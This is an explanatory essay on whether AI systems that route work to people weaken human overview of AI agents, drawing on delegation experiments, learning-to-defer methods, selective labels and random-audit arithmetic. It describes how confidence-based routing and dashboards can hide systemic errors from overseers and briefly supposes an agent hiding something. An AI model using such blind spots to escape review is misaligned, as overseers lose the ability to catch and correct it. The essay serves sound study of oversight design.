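# Does letting AI allocate work cost people the overview they need to oversee AI agents?

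## What is machine allocation, and what overview might people lose?

In machine allocation, an AI system rather than a person decides which tasks, cases or information go to which person or other AI. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to assign jobs, put them in order and set performance measures for the people who do them (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out many steps of a job without a person directing each one, bring the same arrangement to office work. They can settle routine cases themselves and pass only the rest to staff.

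The same staff often also oversee the agents, and critics worry that machine allocation makes this harder. People who see only the cases a machine sends them may decide each one well but lose track of the work as a whole. They may then miss problems with the agents that no single case reveals. On a larger scale, this worry relates to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over their roles in its institutions.

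### Tasks, information and attention

In an invented example, a shop's refund department receives 2,000 claims a day. AI agents settle 1,900 of them without a person (the kept cases) and send the other 100 to a staff of six (the routed cases).

The system allocates tasks when it sends a disputed claim for a wedding dress to one clerk and a suspected fraud to another, and handles a claim for a broken kettle itself. It allocates information when it compiles the manager's weekly report, or when it writes the half-page that a clerk reads alongside a claim and mentions the photograph but leaves out the customer's two earlier claims. It also allocates requests for human attention when an agent stops to ask for approval before paying out a large sum, raises an alarm, or carries on without doing either.

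Control over people's attention can matter even when nobody is waiting to be assigned a task. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles without watching them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations to that person and make the time-critical decisions themselves. The person is responsible for the whole fleet, but the software largely determines when they look at it. When many agents share a job, one of them may act as orchestrator, dividing the work among the others and selecting what to report to people, so a single program allocates tasks, information and attention.

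The reverse arrangement is human-led delegation, in which a person decides which tasks to hand to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied both arrangements with people and an image classifier working on the same pictures. Either party can delegate by doing the task when certain of the answer and handing it over otherwise. This works only if the delegator has metaknowledge, the ability to judge correctly whether one's own answer is likely to be right. The human participants had too little of it, and the person and AI together beat the AI working alone only when the AI delegated. Computer scientists build such a delegator through learning to defer, which trains an AI to choose for each case whether to answer or pass it to a person. Engineers who study people and machines similarly distinguish automation by who controls the allocation.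 In adaptive automation the machine changes who does what, and in adaptable automation the person does.

The direction of delegation also affects people's overview. A person who applies the rule case by case has to look at every case before handing it to an agent, while under machine allocation nobody has to look at the cases the AI keeps. This difference doesn't always hold, because a manager who tells the agents to settle everything under $50 is also leading the delegation but will see none of those claims.

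### Overview is not the same as skill

Overview is a person's working knowledge of the whole stream of work: what comes in, who handles it, what the results are, and how the work is changing. The nearest established concept is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes three levels in her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state in the near future. For example, a refund manager at level 1 knows that claims for one brand of kettle have doubled since Monday. At level 2, the manager understands that the cause is probably a bad batch rather than dishonest customers. At level 3, the manager expects customers to return the rest of the batch by the end of the month.

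Endsley's definition limits situation awareness to a particular volume of time and space, and that limit matters a good deal for machine allocation. A clerk can reach all three levels of awareness about the claim on the screen by reading it, seeing that it is honest, and predicting that the customer will accept a replacement. This awareness does not extend to the other 1,999 claims, so the clerk can have it and still lack an overview, which is situation awareness of the whole stream.

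Awareness seems to matter for performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. But a pilot needs to be aware of the situation he or she is acting in, while a clerk can get through the day's claims without being aware of the rest of the department. This is one reason the loss of overview might go unnoticed for a long time. The Academies also note that information held somewhere in a team is no use if the member who needs it doesn't have it. A database of every claim therefore doesn't by itself give the manager an overview.

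Skill is different from overview, though writers on automation often discuss the loss of both together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace both ideas back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, until the operator is least prepared when they are needed. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, treat the two as related but distinct things to protect when an organisation decides how much to automate.

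Under machine allocation, skill at judging claims and knowledge of the whole department can move in opposite directions. A clerk who receives only the hard claims, about seventeen of the hundred each day, may become better at them than any clerk in the old department without knowing whether refusals rose last month. A new manager who skims everything may know the state of the department but be very bad at spotting a forged receipt.

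Loss of skill and loss of overview also need different remedies. To keep people in practice, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system should occasionally give them tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI, and that it should pick tasks for junior staff at the edge of their ability. Cases picked for their teaching value will maintain skill, but they give people a poor overview of the whole stream because the machine has again chosen them for a purpose. A random audit, in which people review cases drawn by chance from the whole stream whatever the AI's confidence in them, serves overview better. It may offer little practice, though, since most of the cases will be dull.

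### Overseeing a case and overseeing a system

Oversight means monitoring AI systems and being able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition, describing oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. It says oversight can take place in three layers, two of which bear directly on machine allocation. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses data from many cases over days or weeks, and leads developers to retrain the system or the organisation to redesign the task around it. The third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

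Other sources use other names for this distinction. In the report by Langer and colleagues, a working group on hiring software separated reviewing individual matches between applicants and jobs from monitoring the algorithm's performance. It also separated individual risks from aggregate ones, such as long-term discrimination. The National Academies describe "on-the-loop" control, in which nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens, but the person can switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" control, in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. People can oversee large volumes this way, but they discover harm to individuals late. The clerk has the opposite weakness, noticing individual harm at once but aggregate harm perhaps never.

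A systemic problem is a fault in the pattern across many cases that may not be visible in any single case. Suppose the refund agents refuse 6% of claims written in fluent English and 9% of equally sound claims written in halting English. A clerk could defend the rule behind each refusal, so even careful review of individual cases will not reveal the fault, which is the difference between the two rates. Staff also see hardly any of these refusals, because the agents are confident about them and don't route them for review.

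*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) classes monitoring a system's performance as an additional duty that an overseer may have, not as part of human oversight itself. Two of the paper's co-authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, later co-wrote the broader definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The narrower account still requires "epistemic access", which includes sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what state it is in and what risks it poses. An overseer who knows only the routed cases could meet this requirement for a risk confined to one claim, but not for the gap in refusal rates.

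### The argument in four premises

The case against machine allocation draws on research into automation, experiments on delegation, studies of oversight and recent writing about AI agents. None of these literatures supplies the whole of it. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. The allocator determines what people see.
2. Noticing systemic problems requires knowledge of what the allocator did not send them.
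3. Accurate routing does not preserve that knowledge.
4. Summaries and dashboards do not fully replace it.

Therefore, machine allocation weakens people's oversight of AI agents.

Almost by definition, the allocator determines what people see. Gaube and colleagues treat access to information as a precondition of successful monitoring, and observe that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. But the allocator is seldom people's only source of information. Clerks may be allowed to open any file, for example, and they also hear about problems from angry customers who call.

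People need to know about kept cases because of what a systemic problem is, and Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signals emerge only at aggregate levels. But the "knowledge" in the second premise need not come from reading the cases. A manager who had never opened a claim could see the gap from a count of refusals by type of English. The premise is safe only if such counts qualify as knowledge, and the argument then depends largely on the fourth premise, about summaries and dashboards.

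The closest published statement about accurate routing is a short passage in Tomašev and colleagues. They argue that as agents take over routine work, people will step in only for complex edge cases and critical failures, and will be poorly equipped to handle them without the situation awareness that routine work used to provide. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it concerns whether people can deal with the hard cases that reach them. The third premise also requires that people fail to notice patterns in the cases that do not reach them, which could happen even if the routing makes no mistakes. If a router correctly sends every doubtful claim to a clerk and keeps every clear one, the clerk no longer sees the ordinary claims that might have helped them judge what is unusual.

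The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. In its favour, *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) applies Endsley's three levels to the reports that people and AI systems exchange when one takes over a task from the other. A list of facts covers only perception. Someone told that "the door is locked" also needs to know that the door blocks the way to the current goal and that a particular key will soon be necessary. If a report lists everything without marking what matters, the recipient has to interpret the facts alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people missed small but consequential errors when they checked an agent's work in a long display of its steps with summaries in between. But the participants were checking individual workflows, so the finding bears on the quality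 of summaries and only indirectly on overview. Against the premise, the hiring group in the report by Langer and colleagues lists dashboards that combine aggregate and individual data as one requirement for effective oversight. The word "fully" makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means the premise could hold even if a dashboard could replace nearly all of what people lost.

### The opposing case

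The argument depends on there being a better alternative to machine allocation, and defenders of allocation can fairly ask what it is. If the six clerks had to read all 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, they would have a little under a minute and a half for each, compared with almost half an hour when only 100 claims are routed to them. It's also possible that no one in the old department had an overview, since each of the forty clerks handled fifty claims and saw only a fortieth of the stream.

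The volume is worse with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues, who are critical of current agent design, say an overseer would have to follow reasoning traces, plans, tool choices and exchanges between components, all dense and produced faster than people can meaningfully review. Frequent approval requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop attending to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can set in unnoticed, long before any particular failure. Overseers then have all the information in front of them but no overview of it, so they reach level 1 of Endsley's scale at best.

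So a filter may improve awareness. Irons and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that automating information gathering, and sometimes analysis, can raise situation awareness, while automating the decision lowers it. Under the refund department's machine allocation, the agents collect and sort the evidence, which should raise the clerks' awareness, but they also settle 95 per cent of the claims, which should lower it.

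The dispute is about how to choose what people read, since nobody seriously proposes that they read everything. A router built to get each claim right will send people the claims on which their judgement adds most. Even if the router is accurate, those claims and any accompanying reports may not tell people enough about the rest.

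## Do teams do better when the AI decides who handles what?

Teams can do better when the AI decides who handles each case, but only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well and people get a fair share of the cases it gets wrong right. An experiment with an older image classifier met both conditions and produced a large gain. Experiments with language models since 2025 have produced gains ranging from almost nothing to a few percentage points.

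None of these experiments directly tests the four premises. They measure what an organisation would lose if it stopped letting AI allocate work. The third premise assumes that work can be routed accurately, and the experiments also show how achievable that is.

### A hundred photographs

Fügener and colleagues used Inception v3, a Google image classifier from the mid-2010s. Its abilities are now only of historical interest, but the experiment's design still matters. The researchers took 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. For each photograph, online participants chose one of ten labels, each shown with thirteen example pictures, and earned five cents for every correct answer.

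The first study, in August 2018, had 449 participants. 149 worked alone. Another 154 could press a button to hand any photograph to the AI. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answer, and they earned the five cents if it was right. The remaining 146 worked with an AI that decided which photographs to hand to them. The AI gave each possible label a score, used as an estimate of the probability that the label was correct. It answered if its highest score for a photograph was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone, and otherwise passed the photograph to its partner.

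| Arrangement | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation, with hindsight | 89.9% |

The simple threshold added ten points to the AI's own accuracy, and perfect allocation would have added 12.9. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for any value between 0.65 and 0.81. People who could delegate to the AI beat those working alone by 2.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they did worse than the AI alone.

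These percentages come from the working paper. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), reports the same pattern, with the AI benefiting even from partners who were poor classifiers.

Fügener and colleagues ran another study in 2021, with the same images at a lower resolution, to check whether the AI had delegated well only because it had trained on similar photographs. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone averaged 48%. Routing still added nine points to the AI's accuracy at the best threshold, and it was more accurate than either the AI or people alone at every threshold below 0.95. The nine-point figure slightly overstates the gain because the researchers found the best threshold after the fact, but the classifier's confidence was clearly still informative on images much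 harder than those it had learned from.

### Why people delegated badly

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for the poor results of human-led delegation. People might have lacked a good strategy, been reluctant to use the AI, or misjudged their own ability. In a second study, 453 new participants rated their certainty about every photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to classify a photograph themselves only when their certainty was 4, and to delegate the rest. The software applied this rule automatically for the remaining participants.

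People seemed willing to delegate. Those who heard the advice delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% for those who didn't. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice, and to 77.5% when the software enforced the rule. Even with the rule enforced, accuracy was not significantly higher than the AI's alone.

The remaining explanation is poor metaknowledge, especially about the hard photographs. People's certainty was somewhat informative overall. When those in the first group kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1 and 87% of the time at certainty 4. Average certainty closely followed average accuracy among the 59 images that most people could classify, but had almost no relation to it among the 41 that fewer than 70% of people got right. People delegated those harder images more or less at random. Knowing when to delegate matters most in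 hard cases, so even fairly good self-knowledge on the easy ones was of little use.

Feedback did not help either. In another study with 289 participants, half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% for the others, and were about as accurate. However, accuracy in both groups was only a little over 50%, far below the 2018 level. The researchers link this to a general decline in the quality of online work during the pandemic. People who are guessing or clicking through will not learn much from feedback, so the study is weak evidence that feedback cannot help anyone.

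Other research also suggests that people are poor at deciding when to rely on an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. MIT Sloan's article about the research, *When humans and AI work best together*, gives two contrasting examples. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

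Most of the experiments had an AI advise a person, who then made the decision. This is closer to human-led delegation, so the average doesn't show that machine allocation works badly. The disappointing results also fit what happened with the photographs. Results varied by kind of work, too. Human-AI combinations tended to lose on decisions and did better on creating content, which only about a tenth of the papers examined.

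It is unclear how much practice could help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example by never telling them whether they had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants got this feedback. With both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the combination tended to outperform the better of the human and the AI working alone, but with explanations and no feedback it tended to do worse than that. These comparisons are between different experiments, which may have differed in more than feedback.

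### Training an AI to delegate

The rule in the photograph experiment depends only on the AI's confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to work from 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. The rule's weakness is that it ignores what the person is good at. If a clerk is as likely as the AI to misjudge a certain kind of refund claim, there's no point in passing it on, however unsure the AI is. And a claim the AI is fairly confident about may still be worth passing on if the clerk would almost never get it wrong.

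Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the person's ability into the training. The system learns to minimise the following loss, here in Leitão and colleagues' notation:

$$L_{\text{system}} = \sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L_{\text{CE}}(Y_i,\hat{Y}_{M,i}) + s_i\,L_{0\text{-}1}(Y_i,\hat{Y}_{H,i}) + s_i\,\gamma_{\text{defer}}\Big]$$

The sum runs over all the training cases. For case *i*, *Y* is the correct answer, *Ŷ* with the subscript *M* is the model's prediction, and *Ŷ* with the subscript *H* is the person's. The variable *s* is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the case goes to the person. For a case the model keeps, only the first term counts, which is the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it is near zero when the model was confident and right and very large when it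 was confident and wrong. For a case that goes to the person, the loss is 0 if the person is right and 1 if the person is wrong, plus a fixed penalty, *γ*, for using the person's time.

Suppose the model gives a refund claim a 50% chance of being honest. If the system keeps the claim, its loss is 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half, whichever answer is correct. If clerks get such claims right 80% of the time and the penalty for using their time is 0.05, passing the claim on has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system should pass it on. If the receipt is instead a forgery that fools clerks 75% of the time, the expected loss from passing it on is 0.80, so the system should keep the claim even though it can only guess. A confidence threshold would treat the two claims the same way because the model is equally unsure about both.

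Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks together, one to answer cases and the other to decide whether the first network or a person should answer. This lets the answering network specialize in the cases it will keep, at the expense of the rest. Leitão and colleagues point out that this makes the system fragile. If the staff are away for a day, the network has to decide cases it wasn't trained to handle well. Even when the staff are there, it can't give them useful advice on those cases.

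A more basic difficulty is that training the system requires a human answer for every case, but once the router is in use, people answer only the cases it sends them. Leitão and colleagues give the example of fraud detection in online shopping, where analysts might see only 5% of purchases, chosen because the model is unsure about them. When fraudsters change their methods, the system needs new training data, but the only human judgements available come from this unrepresentative sample. So engineers also have a reason to have people review some of the cases that the AI would keep.

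This kind of system also doesn't account for what a clerk knows about the claims they never receive. Its formula applies a charge, *γ*, to every look at a case, but no term depends on that knowledge.

### Working only on what the AI sends

Most early tests of learning to defer used simulated people, or answers that people had given without knowing about any AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) gave 196 participants a share of the work. The task was again to classify images, this time into sixteen categories such as airplane, bear and boat, with visual noise to make it harder. The AI had learned to estimate how confident a person would be about each image, and it delegated an image when that estimate exceeded its own confidence.

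Two groups received only images the AI had delegated to them, but only one of the groups knew this. A control group received images drawn at random. Both delegation groups classified images more accurately than the control group and found the task more satisfying. Together with the AI, they outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Knowing about the delegation made no difference, so Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the change in the work itself was responsible.

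People's accuracy improved partly because the AI sent them images that it predicted they would classify well. Team accuracy also rose, and that measure isn't limited to the images selected for people, because it includes those the AI kept. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvements in performance and satisfaction to a rise in self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task. Better performance could also raise self-efficacy, since people who receive images that suit them may notice that they are doing well.

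If workers feel more competent when a machine allocates the work, no one will learn from their discontent that they have lost track of the rest of it. Hemmer and colleagues also name cancer screening as a possible use, with AI settling simple cases so that doctors can concentrate on complex ones. In breast screening, for example, AI now decides how radiologists read some scans.

Software can also allocate work among people when the machine can't do it. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves and sometimes got stuck. Twenty participants worked in pairs, one in the room and one at a remote screen, and both solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help. The allocation software estimated each person's physical ability, mental ability and responsiveness, and updated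 the estimates after every failure that person handled. It then weighed these against how urgent the problem was, how fast the person had been in the past and how much of the repair work they had already done.

Compared with random allocation, the software raised the share of failures that the pair resolved in time from 69% to 85%. The total time the robot spent waiting for help fell from 313 to 258 seconds. The difference between the time each person spent on repairs fell from 132 to 34 seconds, and the pair solved just as many puzzles. But random allocation is easy to beat. For example, only the person in the room could move an object too large for the robot's gripper, and a human supervisor would presumably have seen that at once. The study shows that a machine can allocate work among people better than chance, but not whether it can do so better than a person.

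### Results with language models

Language models work on tasks much closer to those of today's AI agents. The clearest success is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that used routing to check facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence fifty times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several human raters was correct for 80.6%. When the researchers used the human verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

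The whole gain came from 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%, a difference of about thirty correct verdicts. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the sentences that were hard for the AI. The researchers chose the threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated, although a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

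Jain and colleagues then showed the raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Once they had more practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made them worse. An organisation that tunes its routing and displays only at the start could therefore find later that they no longer suit its staff.

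*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports another fact-checking experiment, in which much the same policy worked best. The AI handled the cases it was confident about, and people handled the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction in view. Almost all of the benefit came from the routing rather than from showing people the prediction. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information, which resembles the failure of metaknowledge in the photograph experiment.

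Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the method on tasks beyond fact-checking and found almost no gain. They collected answers to the same questions from GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and from over 420 people. The tasks included reading long documents, graduate-level science and detecting deception. On the test questions, the model alone scored 68.9%, people by majority vote 49.9%, and the best routing method 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain over the model alone from zero.

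One reason was that there was little to gain. According to Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The other reason was that the model's confidence did not indicate which questions those were. In the photograph experiment, the possible gain was 12.9 points, and the router captured more than three-quarters of it. Here the possible gain was about two-thirds as large, and the router captured around a twentieth of it.

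The confidence scores were least useful on the deception tasks, where they separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People could have helped on these tasks. In one set, they were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%), and they tended to catch social manipulation while the model caught technical threats. But a router that relies on confidence could not have reliably identified when to ask them. If the same holds for overseeing AI agents, routing may work worst when an agent is hiding something.

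Xu and colleagues used lay people, and experts might have added more, especially on the science questions. But the AI was much better than its human partners, and the best routing methods left it between 93% and 99% of the questions. A system built only for accuracy will send people fewer cases as the AI improves, even if its rule never changes. People would then see less of the work without anyone having decided that they should.

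### Experts who watched the AI

People do not always delegate badly. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. The teams chose their AI teammates from 16 agents built on language models. In one phase of the game, a player or an AI could interrupt a question as soon as they had an answer, but a team that answered wrongly lost its chance at that question. Teams could mute an AI they no longer trusted, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

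Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. These teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, usually after the AI had already lost the team points. But the teams' decisions followed the evidence. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute it, and teams muted more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning.

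In another phase, the players gave their own answer, then saw suggestions from two AIs before giving a final one. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. That beat the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the better of the two AIs with hindsight. With practice, they also got better at telling which AI to believe when the two disagreed. The question writers designed the questions to require the strengths of both people and machines, which favours teamwork, but the result is still an exception to the rule that people gain little when they are in charge.

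Unlike the people sorting photographs, these players were experts, played for something they cared about, and saw their AIs succeed and fail from one question to the next. Muting an AI for a whole game also required them to judge its general reliability, rather than their own chance of being right on a particular question. That judgement draws on something close to an overview of the AI's work. The tournament therefore suggests that human-led delegation may depend on the kind of knowledge that critics expect people to lose when machines allocate the work.

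The study doesn't show which arrangement is better, because no AI allocated the questions. A simple router may have done poorly, though. When the people and the AIs disagreed, which is the only time it matters whose answer the team uses, choosing the answer by the AI's stated confidence did hardly better than chance.

### Everyone saw all the photographs

In the photograph experiment, nobody had their work allocated by the AI. The 146 people whose answers produced the 87.0% classified all 100 images, on the same screens as the people who worked alone. Fügener and colleagues applied the allocation rule afterwards, taking the person's answer where the AI's score was below 0.717 and the AI's answer for the rest.

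The researchers had good reason to show everyone all the photographs. People in different groups might have classified differently if they had seen different photographs, and the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the delegation rule. The 87.0% is a fair measure of how well that rule combines two complete sets of answers. Applying it to a workplace means assuming that people would judge the hard photographs just as well without the easy ones in between, which the experiment can't test. It also can't show what people would have known about the photographs the AI kept if they had seen only the ones it passed to them.

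Jain and colleagues also applied the routing afterwards in their first experiment, once people had between them rated all the sentences. Xu and colleagues did the same in their basic comparison. Fügener and colleagues suggest that real routing could free people from boring images and leave them the interesting ones, and they acknowledge that it reduces human control. But the headline result measures accuracy and does not cover people who see only routed cases.

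In Hemmer and colleagues' study, the AI classified some images itself and passed others to people. The researchers measured how well participants classified the images they received and how they felt about the task. If the AI had been confidently mistaking boats for airplanes among the images it kept, participants would have had no way to tell, and the researchers did not ask them how they thought the AI was handling those images.

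## Can every routing decision be right while a larger error stays hidden?

A larger error can stay hidden in two ways. Routing can be accurate on average while the AI is confidently wrong about one group of cases and handles them all itself. Every decision can also be right while their combined effect is harmful. Both possibilities bear on the third premise, that accurate routing does not preserve people's knowledge of the cases they don't receive. The support for them comes from arithmetic, mathematical models and software tests, not from observing people at work.

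### A fault at 99% confidence

Suppose the refund department has grown and now receives 10,000 claims a day. The agents give each decision a confidence score, and the 500 claims with the lowest scores go to staff. Then a courier changes the layout of its receipts. The agents mistake the new receipts for forgeries and reject 100 valid claims a day, each with a confidence of 0.99.

Staff never see any of these claims, because 500 others always have lower scores. The agents' overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Their confidence scores also look accurate. A score of 0.99 implies one error in a hundred, so if all 9,500 claims the agents kept had that score, a manager should expect 95 errors. The actual total of 100 is close to that, but all 100 errors affect customers of the same courier.

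*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for cases like these, in which a model is highly confident and wrong. "Known unknowns" are errors made with low confidence, which a router based on confidence is good at finding. In the paper's example of an unknown unknown, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. It can learn to tell the animals apart by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

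The researchers trained classifiers with gaps of this kind and looked for the resulting errors, checking up to a fifth of the confident classifications. Checking the least confident of these first worked worse than grouping cases that looked alike and had similar scores, sampling from every group, and returning to the groups where errors had turned up. The grouping method works because unknown unknowns tend to cluster. The classifier gets all the white dogs wrong for the same reason, so finding one leads to the others. Finding one error with the courier's receipts would also lead to the others, but somebody would first have to look at a few kept claims.

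Confident errors are still common in recent models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions with images and found that all were overconfident on average. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the worst by almost 60. Answers given with more confidence were still generally more likely to be right. But in *Trace2Policy* (2026), an AI system that decided appeals gave "high" confidence to 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. People who reviewed only the decisions without "high" confidence would have read 44 of the 139, found 13 errors and missed 23.

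### What reviewed cases can't show

The refund staff review 2,500 claims in five days. Those reviews provide a lot of evidence about the agents, but the evidence has a problem that statisticians call selective labels, which means that people learn the true outcome only for some cases, and earlier decisions determined which. A familiar example is predicting who will reoffend from the records of defendants whom judges released before trial. Those records can't show whether the defendants who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields with the same problem, including medical diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, lending, financial auditing and content moderation. When an AI allocates the work, its own decisions determine which outcomes people learn.

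Routed cases can mislead clerks about how often the agents are wrong and what they get wrong. Suppose the agents attach a provisional decision to each routed claim, and the clerks overturn 30% of those decisions. The agents are wrong on 2.5% of all claims, counting the 150 errors a day that clerks correct and the 100 that no clerk sees, but a clerk judging by the queue might conclude that they are wrong almost a third of the time. Because the queue is full of blurred photographs, the clerk might also conclude that these are the agents' main weakness, and would have no reason to suspect a problem with courier receipts.

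A formula in Choi and colleagues' paper shows how little the reviews establish by themselves. Each day, the clerks learn from the reviews that the agents were right on 350 claims and wrong on 150. They learn nothing about the other 9,500, so the agents' true accuracy could be anywhere from 3.5% to 98.5%. The lower figure isn't believable, but ruling it out takes other evidence, such as the number of complaints, or trust in the agents' own scores.

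Statisticians can often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in it. If a certain kind of claim has a one in fifty chance of review, each reviewed claim of that kind can stand for fifty. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the selection. This can happen with a strict confidence cut-off, for example, because a claim with a score of 0.99 has no chance of review, and no weight can make up for a case that never appears. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore relies for its exact estimates on an assumption called strict overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some real chance of being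 observed.

### The arithmetic of a random audit

A random audit gives every claim a chance of being reviewed. Suppose auditors review 100 claims a day, drawn at random from all 10,000, and each has a 1% chance of being one of the wrongly rejected claims. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the auditors have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

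One wrongly rejected claim may look like an accident, so suppose the manager starts to suspect the receipts after three. In five days the auditors review 500 claims. If *X* is the number of faulty ones among them, the binomial formula gives

$$P(X\ge 3)=1-0.99^{500}-500(0.01)(0.99)^{499}-\binom{500}{2}(0.01)^2(0.99)^{498}$$

The three terms after the 1 are the probabilities of drawing no faulty claims (0.007), exactly one (0.033) and exactly two (0.084), so the probability of finding at least three is 0.88. But auditors may recognise only half of the errors, perhaps because the agents' reasons for the rejections sound plausible. The chance that any one audited claim reveals the fault is then 0.5%, the three terms become 0.082, 0.205 and 0.257, and the probability of finding at least three falls to 0.46. The audit is still far more likely to reveal the fault than the staff's review of 2,500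 routed claims over the same five days, because none of those claims contains it.

The auditors also have to notice that the errors are alike, because an overall accuracy figure may not reveal the fault. Choi and colleagues simulated audits in which people checked randomly chosen answers from each confidence band, in proportion to the band's size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions right, and audits of 200 answers estimated that accuracy with a typical error of about 2.5 points. The refund agents are more accurate and the auditors check 500 claims, so the typical error would be about 0.7 points. The courier's receipts lower accuracy by only one point, which a manager could easily take for chance.

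### A more confident AI shows people less

Many routers use a fixed threshold instead of a daily quota. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) calculates the threshold by dividing the cost of a human review by the cost of an error. The system should settle a case without a person if the chance of error is at or below that threshold. If a review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $80, the threshold is 5%, and people receive the cases above it.

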